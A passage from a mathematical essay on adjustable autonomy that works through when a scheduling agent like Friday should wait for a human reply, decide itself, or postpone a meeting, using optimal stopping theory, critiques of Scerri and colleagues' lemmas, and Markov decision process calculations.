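where h′ is the slope of the response rate and W″ measures how fast the cost is accelerating. The point is a peak if h′(T)·g is less than W″(T), and a trough if it is greater. The running example passes this test because its response rate is level and its costs accelerate. If the response rate is rising and costs are not accelerating much, the test fails.

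Response rates often rise with time. Someone listening to a talk that will end within twenty minutes becomes more likely to answer with each passing minute, because the end is getting nearer. A bus likewise becomes more likely to arrive the longer one waits, and mathematicians have studied this case in some detail.

### Walk or wait for the bus

In *Walk versus Wait*, Chen, Kominers and Sinnott (2008) asked whether Justin Chen should walk to Scott Kominers's house or wait for a bus that is faster but comes at an unknown time. The bus represents the human, and walking represents the agent's own decision. The quality gap is the time saved by riding, and the wait cost is one minute for each minute waited.

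Suppose the walk takes 18 minutes and the ride takes 6. Buses run every 20 minutes, but Justin doesn't know the timetable, so the next one is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 20 minutes. If he waits for it, the trip takes 10 + 6 = 16 minutes on average, compared with 18 if he walks immediately. If he waits up to eight minutes before walking, he has a 40% chance of catching a bus, and the trip takes 19.6 minutes on average, longer than with either of the other plans.

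The derivative is zero at eight minutes. After t minutes without a bus, the appearance rate is 1/(20 − t) per minute. At eight minutes this is 1/12, and riding saves 12 minutes, so the expected saving from waiting one more minute equals the minute spent waiting. Because the rate keeps rising, the expected saving exceeds the time spent from then on. Anyone who gives up at eight minutes therefore leaves just as waiting starts to be worthwhile.

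Chen and his co-authors found their "optimal waiting time" by setting the expected travel time equal to the walking time and solving for the wait, rather than by differentiating. In this example the solution is 16 minutes, which is a break-even point rather than an optimum, because a traveller who waits 16 minutes and then walks averages 18 minutes, the same as one who walks at once. Their printed formula also has a plus sign where their quadratic equation gives a minus, so if Justin followed it he would wait up to 88 minutes for a bus that comes every 20. If he has to arrive by a fixed time, they tell him to wait until the break-even point or the last moment at which he can still walk, whichever comes first. With 24 minutes to get there, he would wait six minutes and then walk, averaging 19.5 minutes, so he would do better to walk at once, which takes 18.

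Morton (2008), in *A Note on Walking Versus Waiting*, did take the derivative, and found the same condition as for the agent: the appearance rate has to equal one divided by the time saved. His second derivative shows that the expected travel time has a maximum there if the rate is rising and a minimum if it is falling. For an ordinary bus with a rising rate, the choice is therefore between walking immediately and waiting until the bus comes. When the timetable is unknown, waiting is better if the interval between buses is less than twice the time saved by riding, as it is here, with 20 minutes against 24. (A bus that is already late can have a falling rate, and then a limited wait may make sense. The same problem with humans comes up again later.)

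The result carries over to the agent. Suppose decision quality is 4 for the agent and 10 for the human, as usual, the wait cost rises from zero by 0.5 a minute, and the human is equally likely to reply at any moment in the next 20 minutes. A is then worth 4, H is worth 5, and H(8)A, the only strategy that satisfies the takeover condition, is worth 3.2. A program that followed the advice to differentiate and solve for zero, without checking whether the solution was a maximum, would pick the worst timer.

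A timeout doesn't necessarily help, even when costs accelerate. If the same human is paired with the running example's exponential costs, the gain from waiting stays above the cost throughout the 20 minutes, so the agent should never take over, and H is worth 7.32. In the running example, the costs and the average reply time of ten minutes are the same, yet the agent should take over after 13.5 minutes, so the average reply time is not enough to set a timeout.

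In the bus problem, Justin can start walking and still catch a bus at a later stop. In H(T)A, the agent can't begin acting while its question stays open, because its decision is final as soon as it makes one. Chen and his co-authors argue that intermediate stops make no difference to the bus problem. Arora (2008), in *A Note on Walk versus Wait*, points out that their formulas count part of the distance twice and ignore the time spent walking to the next stop, but accepts the conclusion. Morton accepts it only in part. By his formula, walking beats waiting in the example above if Justin has more than a 56% chance of catching a bus that comes up behind him.

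### When looking one step ahead is enough

The takeover condition compares stopping now with waiting one more moment. This can mislead, as in the bus example, because it ignores everything after that moment. Statisticians had already worked out when the comparison is reliable, as part of the theory of optimal stopping, which studies when to stop a process whose reward depends on the stopping time.

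Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, consider a person who receives a sequence of payoffs and can stop at any step. The one-step rule is to stop as soon as the current payoff is at least the expected payoff from continuing for exactly one more step. They call a problem *monotone* if, once the rule's condition for stopping holds, it holds at every later step. They prove that for monotone problems, under some technical conditions, no other stopping rule has a higher expected payoff.

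Their main example is a search in which each observation costs money and the searcher keeps the best one found. Imagine selling a house to buyers whose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and £100,000. Each new offer costs £2,000 to obtain, and old offers stay open. When the best offer so far is £80,000, the next has a one-in-five chance of beating it, by £10,000 on average if it does. The expected gain is therefore £2,000, the same as the cost. The seller should accept the first offer of £80,000 or more, and can expect to net £80,000 after paying for the search. The argument assumes that each further offer costs at least as much as the previous one. If offers became cheaper later on, a seller who stopped early might miss offers worth paying for.

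*Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules* (Ross, 1969) covers problems in continuous time, such as the agent's. Its condition is that the set of situations in which one would stop under the short-sighted rule must be closed, meaning that the process can't leave it after entering. One of the paper's examples is a house seller who receives offers at a rate that never rises and whose running costs never fall. For the agent, if the qualities are constant, the equivalent is that the response rate h never rises and the slope W′ never falls. The bracket h·g − W′ then never rises, so it can't become positive again after reaching zero, and the best time to take over is when it first reaches zero.

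With no deadline, the running example is a monotone problem, so 13.5 minutes is the best takeover time overall, not just better than nearby times. Christensen and Irle (2017), in *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems*, add that in the monotone case the same rule works for every time horizon. With a ten-minute deadline, the agent should wait the full ten minutes, and with a 20-minute deadline it should still take over at 13.5. For problems with no time limit, the textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* requires extra conditions to ensure that very long finite problems approximate the endless one. The theorem is still in regular use, and *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) builds on it to study people who may stop more than once.

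The running example is no longer in the monotone case if the human is on an underground train and certain to be out of reach for the first five minutes, after which the response rate is the usual 0.1 per minute. At the start, waiting cannot bring a response, but the delay still lowers utility, so under the one-step rule the agent decides at once, for a utility of 3.80. If it instead waits and takes over at 13.5 minutes, its expected utility is 5.44. The agent has to look beyond the first five minutes to find this benefit, because taking over at five minutes, just as the train comes above ground, gives an expected utility of only 3.46.

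### The deadline trap

The deadline also breaks the monotone condition. W′ drops to zero there, but h·g stays positive because the human can still answer. Waiting longer then does no further harm, so an agent that has waited until the deadline should keep waiting.

The expected utility of H(T)A therefore rises until T*, falls as costs accelerate, reaches a low point at the deadline, and then climbs towards the value of H. Setting the derivative to zero finds only T*, so the agent has to compare the expected utility at T* with that of H before choosing between them.

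With a 20-minute deadline in the running example, H has an expected wait cost of 2.76 and an expected utility of 7.24. Taking over at 13.5 minutes gives an expected utility of 7.10, and taking over at the deadline gives only 6.43. An agent that waits past 13.5 minutes before taking over does worse than 7.10 unless it waits more than 37 minutes in total.

The two options are equally good when the deadline, after which further delay does no more harm, falls at about 20.5 minutes. If the deadline is earlier, the agent should leave the decision with the human, and if it is later, the agent should take over at 13.5 minutes. When the deadline comes before 13.5 minutes, the utility has no early peak, because waiting is worthwhile before the deadline and harmless after it.

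How seriously to take this depends on what a deadline means in practice. The model assumes that an answer is worth just as much after the deadline as before. That may hold for a question about next month's speaker, once the programme has been printed with a gap in it and further delay does no more harm. It is hard to believe for a meeting. If costs stop growing because the attendees have gone home, an answer about whether the user will attend is no longer worth 10. If answers after the 20-minute deadline were worth nothing, H would drop from 7.24 to 5.89, and taking over at 13.5 minutes would be clearly better. The agent can't tell from the wait-cost curve alone whether a late answer would still be useful.

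### Lemma 1: should the agent ever take over?

Scerri and colleagues address the comparison with H in their Lemma 1. For any strategy that ends with another party in control, it gives a condition under which adding a final A would improve the strategy. The agent should eventually take over if, at some moment, the expected cost of continued waiting exceeds the difference between the human's decision quality and its own. The idea is right. If the condition never holds before the deadline, the agent can ignore every strategy in which it takes the decision back from the human.

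To derive the exact condition, suppose that t minutes have passed with no reply, and write R for the time at which the reply will eventually come. If the agent takes over now, it gets Q_A − W(t). If it leaves the decision with the human for good, it can expect Q_H minus the average of W(R), taken over replies that come after t. Taking over is better if

E[W(R) | R > t] − W(t) > g,

where the vertical bar means "given that". The average has to include replies both before and after the deadline L, and to count only cases in which the human is still silent at t:

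E[W(R) | R > t] = [∫ₜᴸ f(s)·W(s) ds + (1 − F(L))·W(L)] / (1 − F(t)).

In the running example with a 30-minute deadline, waiting has reduced utility by 3.0 at 13.5 minutes. If the agent keeps waiting, the total reduction averages 28.1. The difference of 25.1 is far more than the quality gap of 6, so the agent should take over at some point, which is consistent with the utilities of 7.10 and 2.17.

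The condition in the 2002 paper is

∫ₜᴸ f(s)·W(s) ds − W(t) > g,

with the qualities evaluated at t. (The paper uses its own symbols for the density and the deadline.) Two things are missing. The integral isn't divided by 1 − F(t), so it mixes in the probability of answers that the agent already knows it hasn't received. And it stops at the deadline, leaving out the human who replies later, who still causes the full cost W(L).

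These omissions change the advice. With a 30-minute deadline, the left side of the printed inequality is highest at the start, when it is 3.62. That is below 6, so under the printed test the agent would leave the decision with the human, although doing so is worth less than a third as much as taking over at 13.5 minutes. At the start, no time has passed without a reply, so dividing by 1 − F(t) makes no difference. The whole error comes from leaving out late replies, which contribute 4.02 to the expected cost. Including them gives 7.63, which is above 6, so the test gives the correct result.

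| Deadline (minutes) | Utility of H | Utility of H(13.5)A | Exact test | Printed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.24 | 7.10 | Leave it with the human | Leave it with the human |
| 25 | 5.33 | 7.10 | Take over | Leave it with the human |
| 30 | 2.17 | 7.10 | Take over | Leave it with the human |
| 35 | −3.05 | 7.10 | Take over | Take over |

The result of the exact test changes at a deadline of 20.5 minutes, where H and T* are equally good. The result of the printed test doesn't change until the deadline reaches 34.7 minutes, when H is already worth less than −2.

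Scerri and colleagues may have meant f to be the density given no reply so far, since they say elsewhere in the paper that the response probabilities should reflect the situation at that point in the strategy. That reading fixes one omission, but the test still leaves out late replies and gives the wrong answer for deadlines between 20.5 and 27.4 minutes. Neither version of the test affects the utilities they calculate for H and H(T)A, which come from separate formulas that handle late replies correctly. The error affects only people who use the lemma, as the paper recommends, to discard strategies without calculating their utilities.

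The generous reading also fits the paper's conclusion. Scerri and colleagues state that if costs don't accelerate and the response rate is constant, an agent that has handed over control should leave it with the human indefinitely, because the expected cost of further waiting stays the same. With a straight-line cost of c a minute and no deadline, the exact condition reduces to c/ρ > g. The left side is the cost of an average wait, which is the same after an hour of silence as after a minute. In the printed inequality, the left side shrinks as t grows.

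Their conclusion needs a qualification. If c/ρ is less than g, the agent was right to ask and should never take the decision back. If c/ρ is greater than g, asking was a mistake, and the agent should decide for itself as soon as it notices. The expected cost of further waiting is constant, so an hour of silence doesn't change the case for waiting.

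## When is it worth paying to postpone the decision?

If a human hasn't responded, an agent can wait, decide alone, or postpone the decision (D). Moving a meeting is the easiest example to picture, but Scerri and colleagues also let the agent delay a decision by reordering or reassigning a team's tasks.

Suppose nine people are due to meet a user who hasn't said whether she is coming. Until the meeting is due to start, they are at their desks and lose no time. After that, they sit in the meeting room and lose nine person-minutes every minute. If the agent delays the meeting by 15 minutes just before it starts, all nine have to rearrange their afternoon once, but the user gets 15 more minutes to answer without keeping them waiting.

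If the agent postpones the meeting only after the nine people have waited ten minutes, they have still lost those 90 person-minutes.

### The wait cost after a postponement

Let the agent postpone at time S, for a price k, and set the wait-cost clock back by v minutes. Until S, the wait cost is W(t) as before. At S the agent pays k and the clock jumps from S to S − v. By some later time t the clock reads t − v, so the waiting since the postponement has added W(t − v) − W(S − v). The total cost of a decision at t is therefore

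C(t) = W(S) + k + W(t − v) − W(S − v).

In the running example, let v be 10 minutes and k be 1, and suppose the agent postpones after ten minutes. By then the loss from waiting is 1.48, and postponing adds 1, for a total of 2.48. Postponing also resets the clock to zero, so the next ten minutes add only 1.28. The total at minute 20 is 3.76, compared with 10.92 if the agent had not postponed. At minute 30 it is 13.20, compared with 80.7.

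Scerri and colleagues describe the same steps in words, but the formula they give in the text has two signs reversed. It subtracts W(S − v) from the utility and adds W(t − v), which would make the team better off the longer it waits after a postponement. At minute 30 the total cost would be −8.24, which is a gain. The signs in their equation 6, the full formula for the strategy HDA, follow from the definition. The journal's copy of the paper has the same contradiction, so it isn't a transcription error. Equation 18, which expands the formula for exponential replies and costs, agrees with equation 6 and reproduces the utilities below, so the error seems confined to the formula in the text.

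### When to postpone and when to take over

HDA now has two times to choose: S for the postponement and T for the takeover. The easiest way to find them is to add up costs minute by minute, weighting each minute by the chance that the human is still silent:

EU(HDA) = Q_H − g·(1 − F(T)) − W(0) − ∫₀ˢ (1 − F(t))·W′(t) dt − k·(1 − F(S)) − ∫ₛᵀ (1 − F(t))·W′(t − v) dt.

The second term is the quality lost when the agent has to decide for itself. The agent incurs k only if no answer has come by S, and after S the harm from waiting grows at the slower rate W′(t − v).

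Differentiating with respect to T gives the takeover condition from before, with the clock set back:

h(T)·g = W′(T − v).

If the response rate and the qualities are constant, the left side is the same number as it was without a postponement. The clock must therefore show the same reading at takeover, which now happens v minutes later. A ten-minute postponement moves the best takeover time in the running example from 13.5 to 23.5 minutes. (If the response rate falls as the silence goes on, the shift is shorter than v.)

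Differentiating with respect to S gives

dEU/dS = (1 − F(S))·[h(S)·k − (W′(S) − W′(S − v))],

so the best moment to postpone satisfies

W′(S) − W′(S − v) = h(S)·k.

If the agent waits one more minute before postponing, the human might answer in that minute and save it the price of postponing. The expected saving is about h times that price. But during that minute, costs grow at the old rate instead of the slower one. The agent should hold off as long as the expected saving is larger than this extra cost. With exponential costs, the difference between the two rates keeps growing, so the point where the saving equals the extra cost is the best time to postpone, not the worst.

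With v = 10 and k = 1, the condition becomes 0.0346·exp(0.2S) = 0.1, which gives S = 5.3 minutes. The clock then goes back to −4.7 minutes, before the agent asked. The exponential formula allows negative times, where the cost grows more slowly than it did at the start.

| Plan | Chance of paying for D | Decision quality | Wait cost | Expected price | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No postponement, take over at 13.5 | none | 8.45 | 1.35 | 0 | 7.10 |
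| Postpone at once, take over at 23.5 | 100% | 9.43 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 7.71 |
| Postpone at 5.3, take over at 23.5 | 59% | 9.43 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 7.88 |
| Postpone at 13.5, take over at 23.5 | 26% | 9.43 | 1.71 | 0.26 | 7.46 |
| Postpone at 5.3, take over at 13.5 | 59% | 8.45 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 7.26 |

In the last row, the agent accepts the penalty for postponing the decision but doesn't use the extra time, so it loses most of the benefit. An agent that adds a postponement to an existing plan also has to recalculate when to take over.

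The obvious plan is to postpone at 13.5 minutes, when the agent would otherwise decide alone, and this is still an improvement. Waiting ten more minutes gives a 63% chance of an answer that is better by 6, which is worth 3.79, against an expected loss of 1.40 from the delay. The difference, 2.40, is the largest penalty for postponing that is worth accepting at 13.5 minutes. An agent that postpones at the best moment can accept a slightly larger penalty. With a penalty of 2.77, the best moment is 10.4 minutes, and the agent would then just break even with one that never postpones.

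The quality gap g affects whether postponing is worthwhile, but it doesn't appear in the condition for S, so the best time to postpone depends only on the price, the response rate and the costs. In the running example, doubling the price delays that time by three and a half minutes. If the price is below 0.35, the agent should postpone as soon as it asks.

Scerri and colleagues estimate that rescheduling a lecture to a full room at 5 p.m. on a Friday carries about ten times the penalty of rescheduling a small informal meeting with colleagues. If the informal meeting's penalty is 1, the lecture's is about 10, far above the limit of 2.77. They leave postponement out of their speaker auctions because the penalty for rescheduling the whole research meeting would be too high for it to be useful.

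The condition for S also shows what kind of wait cost makes a postponement worthwhile. If the wait cost rises in a straight line, W′(S) and W′(S − v) are equal, so setting the clock back doesn't slow the rise and the agent gains nothing by it. The nine people in the meeting room lose time at a steady rate, but only once the meeting should have started. A delay helps because it puts them back in the period before that, when they lose nothing by waiting.

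Scerri and colleagues call postponements after the deadline "valueless" because wait costs have stopped growing. But by their own definition, such a postponement is worse than valueless, because it makes those costs start growing again. If the deadline is at 20 minutes and the agent postpones then, the clock goes back to ten minutes, and waiting can add another 9.44 to the 10.92 already lost, plus the price of the postponement. This makes some sense for a meeting, because if everyone has given up and gone home, setting a new start time means they may have to wait again.

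### Why postponement helps most at middling reply rates

Scerri and colleagues plot the value of a postponement against the user's reply rate and find that it peaks in the middle of the range. A user who hardly ever answers probably won't answer in the extra time either. A user who answers quickly will probably reply soon after the postponement, before the lower costs have made much difference.

The running example shows the same pattern. The table uses the example's costs and qualities, with v = 10 and k = 1, and varies only the average reply time.

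| Average reply time (minutes) | Chance of silence at the original takeover time | Highest price worth paying then | Best utility without D | Best utility with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.03% | 4.49 | 9.60 | 9.61 |
| 5 | 3% | 3.56 | 8.92 | 9.15 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.40 | 7.10 | 7.88 |
| 20 | 60% | 1.42 | 5.23 | 5.92 |
| 60 | 93% | 0.53 | 3.95 | 3.70 |

The second and third columns move in opposite directions. If a fast replier still hasn't answered when the agent is about to take over, they will very likely answer within ten more minutes, so postponing is worth a lot, but fast repliers almost never take that long. A slow replier nearly always does, and ten more minutes then help little. The gain in utility is largest, at about 0.84, for someone who takes 12 or 13 minutes on average to reply. The agent should not pay to postpone for someone who takes an hour.

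The advice that Friday should have delayed the meeting when a busy user didn't answer therefore depends on how quickly that user usually replies. For a user at a workstation, who answers within five minutes on average, a postponement is a safeguard that does little harm and will seldom be needed. For a user on a handheld, a ten-minute postponement with this penalty would make matters worse. Those results depend on the invented penalties, but any postponement that is short compared with the average reply time will probably end before the user answers.

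### Lemma 2: a test for adding a postponement

Scerri and colleagues give a general test in their Lemma 2. Adding a postponement to a strategy that has none improves it if, and only if, the expected saving in wait costs is greater than the price:

E[wait cost without D] − E[wait cost with D] > k.

This is right for a plan with a fixed takeover time, provided that both averages cover only cases in which the human is still silent at S, including those in which the agent eventually takes over. For example, postponing at 5.3 minutes and taking over at 13.5 saves an expected 0.75 in wait costs, measured from the start. The agent pays the price of postponing only 59% of the time, so the expected price, also measured from the start, is 0.59. The saving is larger by 0.16, which matches the rise in utility from 7.10 to 7.26.

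The test fails when postponing changes the time at which the agent takes over, and most of the benefit comes from that change. An agent that postpones at 13.5 minutes instead of taking over will wait longer, so its expected wait cost rises by 1.40. The left side of the lemma is then −1.40, so by the lemma the agent should refuse to postpone even at zero cost. But the postponement is worth 2.40 because it makes better decisions possible. Just before stating the lemma, Scerri and colleagues give the extra time for a high-quality response as the reason to postpone, but the lemma's condition has no term for it.

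Their worked example of the lemma has a separate problem. For exponential replies and costs, with the postponement at S, the printed condition is

−(ρ − ω)·ω·ρ·exp(−(ρ − ω)S)·(1 − exp(−ωv)) > k.

When replies come faster than costs grow, ρ is greater than ω and the left side is negative, which would mean that no postponement is worth having, even a free one. This must be wrong, because exponential costs accelerate, so setting the clock back always slows them down, and a free postponement can't do any harm before the deadline. In the running example, ρ is smaller than ω and the left side is positive, but at 13.5 minutes it is less than 0.01.

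The likely cause is a derivative where an integral should be. The product of the reply density and the wait cost is ρω·exp(−(ρ − ω)t), and differentiating it gives the printed expression, minus sign included. The lemma asks for the integral from S onwards, which puts ρ − ω underneath:

[ρω/(ρ − ω)]·exp(−(ρ − ω)S)·(1 − exp(−ωv)).

This is positive when ρ is greater than ω, as it should be, but it slightly overstates the saving because it also sets back the costs from before S. Leaving those earlier costs unchanged replaces ρω with ω² and gives the exact saving for an agent that never takes over and has no deadline. If ρ is smaller than ω, the integral is not finite and the calculation needs a takeover time.

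An agent can still rule out postponements by calculation before searching through strategies, as the paper argues. The safe way is to compute the best utility with a postponement and the best utility without one, choosing the takeover time separately for each, and compare the two.

### How many postponements?

If one postponement is worth its cost, a second might be too. Lemma 3 states that the number of postponements has no general limit, because for any number K, some combination of wait costs, reply times and decision qualities makes a strategy with exactly K postponements optimal. Scerri and colleagues argue for this informally, by letting the cost of a postponement depend on how many came before it. We can prove it with the running example.

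Suppose first that every postponement costs 1. The human's response rate is constant, so only the clock reading changes as the agent waits. Postponing at 5.3 minutes sets the clock back to −4.7, and ten minutes later it reads 5.3 again, which puts the agent in exactly the same position as before. If postponing was worthwhile the first time, it is worthwhile again at 15.3 minutes, at 25.3 minutes, and every ten minutes after that.

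| Postponements allowed, at a price of 1 each | Takeover time (minutes) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 7.10 |
| 1 | 23.5 | 7.88 |
| 2 | 33.5 | 8.17 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 8.28 |
| no limit | never | 8.34 |

Each extra postponement adds about 37% as much as the one before, because that is the chance of the human staying silent for another ten minutes. Scerri and colleagues instead attribute the decline to the first postponement slowing the growth of costs, which makes a second less useful. This is true immediately after the first postponement, but once costs are again growing as fast as they were before it, a second is worth as much as the first was.

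To prove the lemma, choose any number K and suppose that each of the first K postponements reduces utility by 1 and each later one reduces it by 3. The agent should postpone K times if the human stays silent that long, but no more than that, because a loss of 3 exceeds the limit of 2.77.

If every delay carries the same penalty, even an agent that plans perfectly can postpone a meeting almost 50 times. It would do so if it believed that the fiftieth delay was no more annoying than the first and that the user was still as likely to answer. Planning ahead prevents this only if something in the model makes later delays worse than earlier ones.

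Scerri and colleagues point out that a third delay annoys the other attendees much more than the first, and suggest that the penalty for the Kth postponement should be a function f(K). If the penalties in the running example are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the agent should postpone at 5.3 minutes and again at 18.8, then take over at 33.5, which gives an expected utility of 7.99. The penalty for a third postponement is more than 2.77, so the agent should decide for itself instead. In their later planning method, Friday's designers made the penalty depend on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and the time left before the meeting, and set it to infinity from the fourth delay onwards. When they raised the value placed on the attendees' time in one experiment, the plans included more delays, but only for meetings that Friday had already delayed twice.

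Their equation 8 is meant to show whether the Kth postponement is worth f(K):

f(K) < ω·(exp(−ωv) − 1)·[(ρ/δ)·exp(−δT) − (ω/δ)·exp(−δS) − exp(ωS − ρT)],

where δ is ρ − ω. Working through the integral shows that the right side is the expected saving on human answers that arrive between S and T. It leaves out the saving when no answer comes and the agent takes over at T. For a postponement at 5.3 minutes and a takeover at 13.5, the equation gives 0.21 and the omitted part is 0.54. It also compares the saving with the full price, although the agent often gets its answer before it has to pay. With a price of 1, the equation therefore rejects a postponement that would raise utility even with the old takeover time. An agent that relied on it would postpone too rarely. Lemma 3 doesn't depend on the equation, and the proof above doesn't use it.

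### One long delay or several short ones

The agent can also choose how long to postpone the decision. Scerri and colleagues report that the later version of Friday avoided long runs of short delays because a single long delay (D) had a higher expected utility than a strategy such as DDDD. Whether this holds in general depends on how the expected utility lost to a delay varies with its length.

An agent can postpone a decision once for ten minutes or twice for five, and either way it can take over at 23.5 minutes. If every postponement reduces utility by 1 whatever its length, the two short ones give an expected utility of 7.44, against 7.88 for the long one. But if the reduction is proportional to length, so that each five-minute postponement reduces utility by 0.5, the two short ones are slightly better, at 7.92. An agent using short postponements can stop when the human answers. It could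 also make both at once and match the long postponement exactly, so it can never do worse when the reduction is proportional to length.

The advantage is small, though. The two short postponements are better only if each costs less than about 0.53, so adding 0.03 to the cost of each cancels the advantage. For a meeting, the added cost is surely larger, because every delay, whether five minutes or fifteen, means notifying all the attendees again and rearranging their afternoon. After three notices, attendees will also reasonably doubt a fourth.

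The penalty for postponing should also increase with the length of the delay. If a 20-minute delay carried the same penalty as a ten-minute one, it would raise utility to 8.53, and longer delays would raise it further. The penalty k is the only drawback to delay in this model, so it has to include everything that people lose when the meeting starts late. If a designer counts only people's irritation at the notice, the agent will postpone the meeting for too long when the user doesn't respond, perhaps until the next week.

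## How is the best strategy computed when the situation keeps changing?

An agent can fix its takeover time in advance if all it learns while waiting is that no answer has come. Friday could also learn that its user had left the workstation, where replies took five minutes on average, and gone out with a handheld, where they took an hour.

Using the running example's costs and qualities, suppose Friday asks a user who is at her workstation. If she hasn't answered after five minutes, there is an even chance that she leaves for the rest of the afternoon, and Friday can see whether she does. If she stays, Friday should keep waiting until 17.0 minutes, the best takeover time when the average response time is five minutes. If she leaves, Friday should take over immediately, because each further minute of waiting gains only 6/60 = 0.10 and adds 0.11 to the wait cost.

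| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take over at 5 minutes, wherever she is | 7.39 |
| Take over at 17.0 minutes, wherever she is | 7.48 |
| Take over at 11.1 minutes, the best fixed time | 7.93 |
| Take over at 5 minutes if she leaves, at 17.0 if she stays | 8.16 |

Recalculating the takeover time whenever she moves would be enough here, but not always. If she is out with her handheld when Friday asks and will be back at her workstation in ten minutes, a program that uses only her present location takes over after 4.6 minutes, for a utility of 3.95. Waiting for her return and taking over at 17.0 minutes gives a utility of 5.65. The agent therefore has to account for where she might go next as well as where she is now.

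### States, actions, transitions and rewards

Scerri and colleagues compute the best strategy with a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. A state in an MDP records everything about the present that affects what happens next. In their simplest version, the state consists of who has control, whether anyone has responded, and the time, divided into steps. In each state, the agent can transfer control to one of the parties, wait for one step, or postpone.

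Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. If the human has control, they either reply during the next step, which ends the process, or stay silent while the clock moves on. A postponement takes no time and moves the clock back by v. As in the earlier sections, the agent gains the quality of the decision and loses the wait cost that builds up in each step, plus k for each postponement.

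"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If something in the past matters, such as how often Friday has already delayed the meeting, the designer has to include it in the state. The designer also has to include the user's location and the probability that she moves in the next few minutes.

Solving an MDP produces a policy, which specifies the best action in every state. A policy therefore contains many transfer-of-control strategies, and the user's movements determine which one the agent follows.

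### Working backwards through the running example

If time only moves forward, the agent can find the best policy by backward induction, working from the last step to the first. Here the running example has five-minute steps, one human, an average reply time of ten minutes and no postponement. We assume the agent decides at 30 minutes if nobody has decided before then. A later cutoff gives the same plan because the wait cost keeps rising. As before, the agent can ignore the wait costs it has already incurred.

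Deciding alone is then worth 4 at any time. Waiting for one more step from time t is worth

0.393 × 10 + 0.607 × V(t + 5) − c(t).

Here 0.393, or 1 − exp(−0.5), is the chance of a reply within five minutes, and V(t + 5) is the value of the best plan if no reply comes. The last term, c(t) = 0.259·exp(0.2t), is the expected wait cost that builds up during the step until the human replies or the step ends. V(t) is the larger of the two options' values.

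| Minutes without a reply | Decide now | Wait five minutes | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.00 | −7.81 | Decide |
| 15 | 4.00 | 1.15 | Decide |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.44 | Wait |
| 5 | 4.00 | 5.92 | Wait |
| 0 | 4.00 | 7.27 | Wait |

At ten minutes, waiting is worth 3.93 + 0.607 × 4 − 1.92 = 4.44, so the agent should wait. That 4.44 then replaces the 4 in the calculation for five minutes, and so on back to the start. Subtracting the initial wait cost of 0.20 gives the plan an expected utility of 7.07. Under this plan, the agent takes over at 15 minutes. The true optimum is to take over at 13.5 minutes, which has an expected utility of 7.10.

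With ten-minute steps, the agent can take over only at 0, 10, 20 or 30 minutes. It chooses 10, for a utility of 6.91. With one-minute steps, it chooses 14 and loses only 0.003 compared with the best possible time. The loss shrinks quickly as the steps get shorter because the utility curve is nearly flat at its peak. In the worst case, when the best time falls halfway between two steps, the loss would be about 0.10 with five-minute steps and about 0.39 with ten-minute steps.

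How the program counts the wait cost within a step can matter more than the length of the step. Scerri and colleagues use the difference between the wait cost at the beginning of the step and at the end. If the program deducts the whole difference even when a reply comes halfway through, an agent using five-minute steps takes over at ten minutes instead of 15. If the program deducts it only when no reply comes, the agent still takes over at 15 minutes, but its utility is calculated as 7.34, more than any takeover time can achieve. Using the expected wait cost up to the reply, as in the table, avoids both errors.

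As the steps shrink towards zero, the calculation for waiting turns into a differential equation:

V′(t) = W′(t) − h(t)·(Q_H − V(t)).

At the takeover time, V reaches Q_A and stops changing, so V′ is zero, which leaves the takeover condition h·g = W′. Backward induction therefore gives the same answer as the calculus, but it also works when the user's location changes at random and no formula for T* is available.

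Postponement complicates the calculation because it moves the clock backwards. The value at minute 5 depends on the value at minute −5, which in turn depends on the value at minute 5, because the agent can wait until then. One remedy is to include the number of postponements left in the state. The program first solves the states with none left, then uses those values to solve the states with one left.

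With v = 10 and k = 1, an agent's expected utility is 8.25 when the clock reads −5 and it has no postponements left. An agent with one postponement left at minute 5 can therefore expect 7.25 from postponing, compared with 7.03 from waiting and 4 from deciding. The best plan on this grid is to ask, postpone after five minutes, and take over after 25. Its expected utility is 7.87, compared with the exact optimum of 7.88.

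Scerri and colleagues use value iteration, which doesn't need an ordering of the states. It starts with a rough value for every state, recalculates each one from the states that could follow it, and repeats until the values settle.

### Turning the paper's tables into a program

Scerri and colleagues list the transitions and rewards in two tables. A program that copies the entries literally will give different answers from the ones above, for four reasons.

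The tables give the chance of a reply in each step as the area under the reply-time density for that step. In the running example, the chances as seen from the start are 39% for the first five minutes, 24% for the next five and 14% for the five after that. At minute ten, the agent has to divide the 14% by 1 − F(10), the chance that the human hasn't replied by then, as in the response rate. This brings the chance back to 39%. Without this division, the agent would treat the human as less and less likely to answer. With very small steps, it would then take over at 9.0 minutes instead of 13.5 and get 6.78 instead of 7.10.

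The wait costs and the price of a postponement appear among the rewards without minus signs. The accompanying text makes it clear that they are costs, so a program should enter them as negative rewards. An agent that took them as positive would postpone forever and collect the price each time. (The detailed reward function subtracts both costs, but it adds the cost of contacting the user, which has to be negative as well.)

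A postponement sets back the only clock in the state, so it also shortens the time the human seems to have been silent. This is harmless only when the response rate is constant and the program divides by 1 − F. Suppose someone is in a talk and equally likely to answer at any moment in the next 20 minutes. After 15 minutes of silence, an answer is certain within five more. If the agent then postpones the meeting by ten minutes, the clock reads 5, and the MDP puts the chance of an answer in the next five minutes at one in three, although it is still certain. The state needs a separate clock for the time since the agent asked, which multiplies the number of states.

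The MDP ends at the deadline whether or not anyone has decided, so a late answer is worth nothing, whereas the integral formulas count late answers at full value. In the running example with a 20-minute deadline, the best strategy under the MDP is for the agent to take over at 13.5 minutes, while the best strategy under the integral formulas is to leave the decision with the human.

In this case the best policy differs from an optimal strategy, although Scerri and colleagues write that it will "correspond exactly" to one. A program can reproduce the integral model by giving the undecided state at the deadline the quality of the answer still to come, which is 10 here. For a meeting, though, ending the process at the deadline is probably more realistic.

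### The meeting MDP

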